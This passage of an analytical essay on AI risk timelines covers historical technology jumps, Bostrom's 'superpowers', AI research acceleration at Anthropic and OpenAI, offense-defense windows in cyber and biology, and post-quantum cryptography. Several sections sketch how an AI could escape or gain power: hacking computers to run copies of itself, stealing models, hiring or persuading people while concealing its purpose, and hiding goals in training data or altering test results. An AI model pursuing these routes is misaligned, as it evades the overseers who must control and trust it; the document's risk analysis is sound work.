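Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, emphasised the lack of practical experience when he presented the findings. He said biological work required a "hands-on feel" that formal training did not provide, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A group's funds and qualifications may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005), which announced a study of five groups including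 Aum, argues that authorities can judge threats better if they understand how a group learns. By that reasoning, it matters whether Aum could recognise and correct its own mistakes.

The missing experience blocked one route to mass harm, but Aum also had a chemical weapons programme, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. NTI notes that there are very few cases like this to study, so Aum's failure on the blocked route shows that a missing component can hold a group back, but not how often this happens.

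### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps across a much wider range of technologies. Its staff collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, and chose measures with enough historical data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives, bridges and chess programs.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology that had been improving by two units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

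| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 (53%) |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 (39%) |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 (32%) |
| Events that caused the large, robust jumps | 10 |

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a big jump. It supposes that a third of those jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust ones, which would make the share 8%.

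Only some of the jumps came from a missing component. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the clearest explanation, using the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liners of 1909, but it could not fly far enough to cross. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range grew, and the first to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed therefore entered the transatlantic record at once, as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

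The ICBM caused a similar jump in how fast weapons could cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the ocean, so slower missiles could not count toward the record. The R-7 raised the record for carrying a military payload from 288 knots to about 10,000, equal to around 500 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace thinks people could have predicted this if they had tracked rocket speeds separately from aircraft speeds.

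Grace asks whether this pattern is common but does not count the cases. The ten events can be sorted by how she describes them:

| Events | Main reason for the jump | Missing component? |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic flight, ICBM | Speed was ready before range | Yes |
| Two transatlantic telegraph cables | Telegraphs worked on land before a cable could cross the ocean | Arguably |
| Nuclear weapons | New physics, huge spending and a minimum amount of material | Partly |
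| Pyramid of Djoser, the ship *Great Eastern*, George Washington Bridge, Paris Gun | Mostly a decision to build something extreme | Little sign of one |
| High-temperature superconductor | A new kind of material | No |

Two of the ten are clear examples, or five on a generous count. The arrival of a missing part can cause an enormous jump, but such jumps often have other causes.

### Delay, jumps and warning

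In the four military cases, the gap between the first important component and a working combination ranged from five to 24 years.

| Case | Early component | Last part to mature | Working combination | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | V-2 and atomic bomb, by 1945 | Light, powerful warhead (US); re-entry vehicle (USSR) | In service, 1959 | 14 years |
| Armoured warfare | Tank, 1916 | Doctrine and training | France, 1940 | 24 years |
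| British air defence | Radar, 1935 | Command network | Summer 1940 | 5 years |
| Precision bombing | Accurate missiles and heavy bombs, by 1965 | Laser guidance for heavy bombs | 1972, and on a large scale in 1991 | 7 to 26 years |

The length of these delays depends heavily on where the count begins. The delay for armoured warfare is less than ten years if counted from good tank radios instead of the first tank. The ICBM and British air defence also suggest that the final stage of development goes faster once somebody with money wants the whole combination.

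A jump on one measure need not mean an equal jump in military power. The R-7 broke the speed record by a factor of about 35 before its warhead could survive the trip, and the Soviet Union built only six launch complexes for it. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) finds that the first version of a technology is usually almost useless, though it often improves quickly afterwards. For example, the first aircraft to fly the Atlantic non-stop crash-landed in Ireland, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks. This pattern would give people some time between a demonstration and a serious threat.

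Korzekwa describes these patterns as impressions, not tested results, and puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50%. The first nuclear weapons are his clearest exception and the most worrying one. They worked in war because the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable bomb quickly, secretly and from very scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before their first test. A well-funded project designed from the start to produce a weapon may skip the harmless early version.

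In these cases, rivals often had warning but ignored it or prepared for something else. Officers foresaw nuclear missiles in 1945, and laser-guided bombs had hit targets in Vietnam 19 years before the Gulf War. The Soviet Union announced its August 1957 missile test, but few Americans, even experts, recognised its importance, according to The Space Review's *Exploration and annihilation*.

All of this evidence favours combinations that succeeded, which makes missing components look more temporary than they are. Suppose ten weapons are each waiting for a part. Four get it, after 5, 7, 14 and 24 years, and six never do. A historian who studies only the four successes will find an average delay of 12.5 years and miss the six weapons that never worked.

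Hindsight also affects which components seem essential. According to 1914-1918-online's *Military Lessons of the First World War*, people have long used the German victory of 1940 to show the importance of learning the right lessons from an earlier war. If the German attack had failed, historians might now list different missing parts, or say that tanks were never going to decide a campaign. Hindsight distorts how people judge warnings too, because they remember the predictions that came true and forget the weapons that experts expected but nobody built.

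### Software and hardware

Dangers that depend only on software would probably have shorter delays than these historical cases. Atlas took two years from first flight to active service, and the United States had 123 in operation by the end of 1962. A company that trains an AI model with the last missing ability can run many copies on computers it already has. The early, unreliable stage may also be short, as it was for OpenAI's models on AISI's hardest simulated network.

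The older cases are a better guide to attacks that still require laboratory work or special equipment. A lack of doctrine could also delay software attacks, because people may need time to discover how to use several new abilities together. The German army needed a campaign and a winter of retraining to do this with tanks, but AI agents can try combinations thousands of times in simulation.

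## Abilities that supply the missing ones

In each of these historical cases, people had to develop the missing component. An AI system might instead use an ability it already has, called a keystone capability, to acquire the ones it lacks. If a keystone capability arrives early, the lack of a gating capability may delay a catastrophe by much less than past trends suggest.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

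The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six kinds of task that would matter most to an AI trying to gain power, and said a system that does one of them well enough has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | What the system does well | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Higher intelligence |
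| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | A way to reach those goals |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Computers, money or an escape route |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons or surveillance systems |
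| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Money for influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom argued that a system with the superpower of raising its own intelligence could use it to acquire any of the others. He allowed for other starting points too. For example, a system that was only good at strategy might arrange to become the project that human researchers work hardest to improve.

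His argument is strongest in Epoch AI's deep world, where improving one underlying ability improves all the others. If each skill needs separate work, a system excellent at improving AI still has to find the right data and practice for every skill it lacks. Whether it can do so depends on the skill, so it helps to consider separately how the system's existing abilities could supply each missing one.

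### Hacking, persuasion and money

A system that can hack could break into computers, run copies of itself on them and have the copies develop the abilities it lacks. It could also steal a model that already has those abilities. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without a talented research workforce. They also describe escaped AI agents as possible "ticking time bombs" that become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves.

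This route is most likely to fail for lack of computing power. Extra copies help somewhat, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. But if a system knows nothing about growing cells, a thousand copies of it won't either. To gain a really new ability, the system would probably have to train a better model, which takes many chips with fast connections between them. Hacked computers scattered across the internet are a poor substitute, and the owner of a large data centre would probably notice an unauthorised training run.

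Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which AI agents could quickly improve to catastrophic abilities, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people and little compute (less than 100 times what leading developers use for training). A system could therefore cross this threshold and still need far more compute than any hacker could steal.

An AI system could use persuasion or money to get human help with skills it lacks. AI can already out-persuade champion debaters in short text conversations, and a system that did paid work online could hire people it couldn't persuade. It would have to find someone with the missing skill, explain the task without revealing its purpose, and then check the result. Checking is the step most likely to fail, because a system that doesn't understand laboratory work may not notice that its helper has contaminated the samples. Software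 is easier to check, since the system can at least run it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed even though it had money and trained scientists.

Help of this kind can arrive much faster than a new skill, perhaps within days, but the system can't count on keeping it, because the helper can quit, ask for more money or call the police.

### Fast learning

A system that learned new skills quickly would need helpers for less time. It would try a task, see what went wrong, adjust and remember the lesson. Current models can't remember the lesson, but many AI companies are working on this, as One Useful Thing notes. If they succeed, one copy could learn a skill and pass it on to all the others.

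Clymer and colleagues describe a stronger version called recursive learning, in which a model generates its own training data, learns from it and then generates better data for the next round. They call this speculative. It should work best where a computer can check the answers, because otherwise the model may train on its own mistakes.

Slow feedback is likely to be the main obstacle to learning physical skills. If one attempt at growing cells takes three days and a learner needs 100 attempts in a row, learning will take 300 days, however fast the learner reasons. A learner that needed only ten attempts would take 30 days. Running many experiments at once would also help, but somebody has to supply the equipment. A fast learner's advantage in the laboratory therefore comes mostly from needing fewer attempts.

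### Automated research

Research automation could supply more of the missing abilities than any other candidate, and it doesn't require the AI to escape or deceive anyone. An AI writes code for experiments, runs them and finds a better way to train models. The developer then uses its own chips and money to train a new model that way, and the new model may have an ability the old one lacked.

Computing power can limit this route too. Suppose researchers spend half their time on tasks that AI can speed up and half waiting for experiments to finish. Even infinitely fast AI would only double their pace, unless it also reduced the number of experiments or the computing power each one needs. If the missing skill is physical, data is also an obstacle, since a better training method can't make up for data that nobody has recorded.

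The new ability might also arrive without the developer's knowledge. Clymer and colleagues point out that AI agents could hide dangerous knowledge or goals in the large amounts of training data they produce for later models. OpenAI says in the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, that a model could alter test results or generate unsuitable training data, and that this might look like ordinary work. Once automated research is common, a developer may therefore have trouble telling which abilities it chose to give its next model.

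### When a model counts as a researcher

It is hard to say when AI is doing enough research to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest asking whether a company's productivity would suffer more if it stopped using AI agents in its software research than if it laid off half its engineers and researchers. If so, AI automates most of the work. No company can easily test this, but staff could estimate the answer.

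OpenAI's framework of April 2025 made a different comparison. A model reached High for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical meant fully automated AI research. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model that OpenAI released outside the company to meet the High threshold, while the more economical GPT-6.2 Sol fell short. The card describes five tests:

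| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget |
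| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a machine-learning model that makes good predictions on new data |

OpenAI calls the debugging and chip tests "Initial Stage" and the other three "Secondary Stage". Mowshowitz points to a huge jump in the NanoGPT score as a sign of how quickly AI goes from "not that helpful" to "very helpful" at a task. He thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

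All five tests give the model a well-defined problem. A research engineer spends much of the day on such problems, so the tests suit the High threshold reasonably well. They provide little evidence of whether a model can decide which problem is worth solving, so they are a poor guide to how close it is to Critical.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it either fully automates the company's AI research or doubles the overall pace of progress. Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't fully automate the research. METR, which tested an early version, thought full automation unlikely. But it also reported Anthropic's finding that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The argument has been about whether AI has doubled the pace.

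### Inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models and records of how training methods had improved, and held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own better successors) quotes their conclusions at length. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

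The narrower estimate of 1.9 comes from the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and that researchers use AI mainly as an assistant.

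The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make a steeper trend much more plausible and help explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

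A single jump worth six months of progress brings every later ability forward by six months, so the gaps between their arrivals stay the same. A steeper trend also shortens those gaps, as long as it applies to all the abilities.

Other estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers this very weak evidence, because the figures come from informal Slack polls and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. People also misjudge such gains. METR's (2026) analysis of surveys about AI use cites a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

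Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, although others at METR disagree.

In a simple model where research output is proportional to the cube root of coding output, eight times as much code gives $8^{1/3} = 2$ times as much research. A larger exponent gives a higher figure. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which may not be true. METR's *Notes* summarises a study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a standard benchmark's tests. About half of these changes were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

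Before METR's investigation, many experts expected smaller effects. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Engineering is only one part of research, so the effect on overall progress would normally be smaller. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

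Forecasters had also thought a large acceleration unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 8%. A doubling at one company makes 8% look low, but it doesn't settle the question because it used a different measure.

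### The dispute over the doubling

A few days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that using the model did not double the company's pace. Its estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, was almost the same as METR's. thezvi points out that 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data gave a figure of 2 or more, and argues that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling on that evidence.

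Mowshowitz is right that the interval does not justify confidence. But Anthropic's statement was about the effect of AI, and benchmark scores can also rise for other reasons. Overall progress was 1.88 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, as METR estimates, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the same rough calculation, AI alone would have doubled the pace only if overall progress were 2.25 times as fast as before, which is near the top of Anthropic's interval. So Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 may well have been correct, though the data could not establish it.

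The day after the release, Anthropic said in an update to the filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" enough acceleration, and Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The remaining disagreement is about whether the doubling has happened.

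Mowshowitz goes further and finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened parts of Mythos 5.2 to keep it below 2, because METR had tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research. He offers no direct evidence of this motive, and a company can have other reasons for changing a model before release.

Outsiders cannot check much of the underlying case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He says the removed details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the removal leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

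In a review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anyone using a company's published estimates to judge how long the remaining gaps will last should therefore allow for the possibility that its unreleased models are already improving faster than those estimates suggest.

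Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, so some of the speed-up in its trend may come from catching up and changing its priorities. OpenAI's version of the index has too few data points to show whether OpenAI has accelerated too. If Anthropic is mainly catching up, its trend is weaker evidence of how soon anyone will reach abilities that no model has yet.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

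Each improvement in AI can speed up research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The next one then takes more work, so one doubling of speed does not have to lead to another. METR's *Notes* describes a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

A simplified calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research $s$ times as fast, while the next doubling takes $h$ times as much work. If $T_n$ is the time that one doubling takes, the next takes

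$$T_{n+1} = \frac{h}{s}\, T_n$$

If $s$ is larger than $h$, progress keeps accelerating. For instance, if research becomes 1.5 times as fast ($s = 1.5$) and the next doubling is 1.2 times as hard ($h = 1.2$), a doubling that took 12 months is followed by one that takes 9.6 months and then one that takes 7.7. If the two numbers are swapped, the next doublings take 15 and about 19 months, even though AI speeds up the researchers each time.

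A company could see a speed-up of 1.9 in either of these worlds, so a single measurement cannot show which one Anthropic is in. Several more measurements would be needed to learn whether the speed-up keeps growing. METR saw no limit in methods, chips or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of these bottlenecks from the public report.

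### From three years to 19 months

If AI is three years away from a missing skill at the pace of 2024–25, it would take $36/1.9$, or about 19 months, at a constant 1.9 times that pace. If only half of the necessary progress speeds up, for example because the other half is laboratory practice, it would take about 27 months. The table also gives the results for the lowest and highest speeds that would not surprise METR.

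| Speed compared with 2024–25 | All the progress speeds up | Half of it speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 28 months | 32 months |
| 1.9 times | 19 months | 27 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 24 months |

These figures assume a constant speed. If it started at 1.9 and doubled every year, the skill would arrive in about 13 months.

The calculation applies only to forecasts that use the older pace. A forecast of three years based on the 2026 trend already includes some or all of the speed-up, so dividing it by 1.9 would count that part twice.

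The 1.9 figure may also not apply to the missing skill. The AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. So 1.9 is probably too high for skills that lag because they are hard to check or require physical practice, while hacking should benefit much more directly. Automated research would then strengthen the abilities that are already ahead and do much less to shorten the wait for the last one.

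METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, for reasons such as further automation of research. An AI system doing research might eventually learn to design good tests for skills that are hard to check, or build simulations realistic enough to replace some of the laboratory practice. That would remove the cause of the lag, and several late abilities could then improve at once.

### Reverse salients

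Human developers already do something similar by concentrating on whatever is holding their systems back. The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. In One Useful Thing, Mollick applies the term to AI and argues that when a company fixes such a problem, the whole system can suddenly improve.

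His example is making slides. AI models could research a topic and summarise it well for over a year before they could make a good-looking presentation. They had to build each slide by writing code, because image generators were not good enough to draw one. Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw a whole slide as a picture with readable text, which suddenly made the models' research and summarising skills much more useful.

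Some bottlenecks are trivial compared with the work they hold up. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and support, reproduced and updated 12 large medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take one person about 12 years. The system could not email the original researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. A developer could probably remove much of this bottleneck by giving the system an email account. By contrast, even if an AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, the drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which need real patients and take time that no developer can remove.

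Developers choose which weaknesses to fix for commercial reasons, and customers want models that remember what they have learned, recover from mistakes, manage servers and pay bills without supervision. A system would need the same skills to survive on its own. By fixing these weaknesses, a company could supply most of a gating capability such as self-replication without ever working on it directly. Mollick expects little warning before each fix.

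## When attack arrives before defence

More capable models help defenders as well as attackers, because a model that can find a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the people who maintain the program. But attackers can often use the new ability sooner. They need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a repair, test that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on every affected machine.

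Defenders also have to be thorough. If a program has 100 flaws and its makers have a 99% chance of fixing each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one is left. Even a good fix can help attackers for a while. They can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on recently disclosed browser flaws suggest that AI is getting good at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

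### The window formula

The window of vulnerability is the time during which an attack is available and the defence against it is not yet widely in place. Its length is

$$W = D - H$$

Here $D$ is the deployment time, the time defenders take to get a defence widely in place once they have the new ability. $H$ is their head start, the time they have the ability before attackers do. If a repair takes nine months to roll out and defenders have a four-month head start, people are exposed for five months. If the head start is at least as long as the rollout, there is no window of exposure.

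If machines receive the repair at a steady rate, 44% have it by the time attackers get the ability. The other 56% remain vulnerable for anywhere from a few days to the full five months.

An extra month of head start shortens the window as much as a rollout that is a month faster. But a faster rollout also helps with the next flaw, and with flaws that attackers find first. If attackers are two months ahead, the head start is negative and a nine-month rollout leaves an 11-month window. The AI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown flaw, so defenders had no head start.

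### How long a head start lasts

A developer can keep a dangerous model from the public, but its competitors eventually catch up, and some release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can then strip out the safeguards, and nobody can take the model back. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best models overall, and AISI puts them four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If defences take nine months to roll out, a head start of four to seven months leaves two to five months in which attackers can use such a model before the defences are fully in place.

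These lags are averages, so a particular skill could spread faster or slower. A developer can lengthen the head start by giving defenders the model before releasing it to the public. Two months of early access plus a four-month lag give defenders a six-month head start, which cuts the window in the example to three months, as long as the safeguards on the public version hold.

The head start can also end early. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner said the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. A theft would immediately end the defenders' head start over the thief, though other attackers would still have to wait.

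CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* describes a joint statement from agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies expect the hacking abilities of restricted models to become broadly available within the year, whatever AI companies do to limit access. Their forecast fits the open-weight figures, although they cite no classified evidence for it.

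### Letting defenders go first

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let organisations that maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview while the public could not. OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets approved defenders use its models for cyber tasks that the public versions will not perform.

The published results of restricted models are mostly counts of discovered flaws, such as those that researchers found in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber. Finding a flaw protects people only once the repair reaches them. Firefox repairs can arrive quickly because the browser updates itself. The researchers also used the model on the core of Linux, which runs inside routers, televisions and factory equipment. The makers of those devices have to pass on each repair, and some never do. Flaws found by the same model could therefore stay open to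 attack for days in one product and years in another.

People can be slow to install a fix even when it is free. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. A better tool for finding flaws would not have helped those hospitals, because Microsoft had already found and fixed this one.

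AI can also help write repairs, but maintainers still have to check them, because many AI-written changes that pass automated tests aren't good enough to accept. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in a week and a project's volunteers can review ten repairs a day, they will need 100 days to review them all. That uses up most of a four-month head start before anyone has installed the last repair.

### When more searching favours defence

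Attackers may lose their advantage as AI improves. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in some conflicts growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. An army with few soldiers cannot cover a long border, so a small invading force can get through a gap. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to close the gaps.

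Searching for software flaws can work the same way. In a simplified version of the argument, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability $p$ of finding any one of them. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the average number of flaws the attacker can use is

$$100 \times p \times (1 - p)$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if the defender gets only 60% of its discoveries repaired and installed in time.

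| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

With perfect repair, better searching makes the program more dangerous at first and then nearly safe. When repair is slow, most of the danger remains, because attackers can use flaws defenders know about but have not fixed. Defender-first programmes therefore need to fund repair and installation as well as discovery.

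The calculation leaves out two important factors. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. But programmers also keep adding code with new flaws, so the supply never runs out. Nobody knows whether today's models are still on the part of the curve where better searching helps attackers more than defenders.

### Biology's longer window

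Defence takes much longer in biology. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, nearly 11 months after the sequence came out, and most of the world waited longer. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all of that time, and better AI design tools would have saved only a few days.

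Biologists also have trouble using a head start. A software company with early access to a model can search its own program for the flaws an attacker would find, but a vaccine maker cannot prepare a specific vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet. Much of the work begins after the attack, once somebody has noticed the outbreak. If cases doubled every week and nothing slowed them, a 13-week delay would multiply them by about 8,000.

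Defences that work against many pathogens are a better use of the time. Governments can stockpile good masks, improve air filtration and look for unusual genetic material in sewage, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers are ordering. These measures take years to put in place, so biology is where defenders most need to start before the dangerous ability arrives. OpenAI has rated its models Critical in cyber but not yet in biology, so if the ratings are right, there is still some time to prepare.

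### Cryptography in December 2026

Cryptography also takes years to replace. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic curves to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that a powerful enough quantum computer could break both, although today's machines are far too weak. Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on structured lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions with extra regularity that makes the cryptography efficient.

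On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than any other known method, but only for keys much larger than those in use. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also published versions of the main claims in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

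A new attack can be faster than an old one on huge keys but useless on keys of the size people actually use. Suppose the old attack takes $2^n$ steps for a key of size $n$ and the new one takes $n^{100}$. At $n = 256$, the old attack takes $2^{256}$ steps and the new one takes $2^{800}$. The new attack becomes faster only when $n$ is close to 1,000. These numbers are made up, but Anthropic's algorithm has the same drawback.

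The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 researchers, estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel expects people to improve the attack, however. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

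Two days later, the US National Security Agency issued a more alarming warning to the operators of national security systems (NSA, 2026). It also joined two other agencies in a calmer statement, and eight technology companies responded with one of their own. Anews' *Major US tech firms back government push for post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes both statements. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, added warnings on social media.

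| Who | Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 November | A faster quantum attack on some lattice problems, with no practical effect today | Papers and machine-checked proofs |
| NSA, 2 December | AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use | None, and no named algorithm or company |
| NSA and two other agencies, 2 December | AI has solved open mathematical problems that matter for digital infrastructure, but there is no "immediate and widespread threat" | None beyond the agencies' own assessment |
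| Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Organisations should move to the post-quantum standards as soon as possible | None, and no claim that anything is broken |
| Matthew Prince | People should assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected | None |

The undisclosed discoveries the NSA referred to more likely concern older cryptographic methods than lattice methods. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* notes that the agency still requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are both lattice methods, at their highest settings. It would be strange to hurry people onto these methods if lattices were the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* links the NSA's statement to Anthropic's papers, but the agency's advice suggests it was not talking about them.

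That is still only an inference. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reads the advice as a possible reason to abandon some 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, but Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that this is his interpretation of indirect wording. In Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, calls the idea that such curves are broken "a hypothesis". The experts cited in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they too want businesses to move quickly. Anthropic has published proofs of a theoretical result about lattices, but nobody has publicly shown a break of RSA or elliptic curves.

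If the undisclosed discoveries are real, keeping them secret preserves the defenders' head start, because publishing the details would reveal them to attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claim or judging how urgently they need to act, and it can cause panic. Kobeissi complained about the days of speculation before Anthropic's release, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), and asked why reassuring the public had been left to people like him.

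### Years of migration

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, provides unusually good figures on how long new cryptography takes to spread. It has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reported that over 35% of Cloudflare's non-automated traffic used it. That share had passed half by late October that year and reached 73% by December 2026, according to Xataka's *“Hay cosas peores” que romper RSA-2048*.

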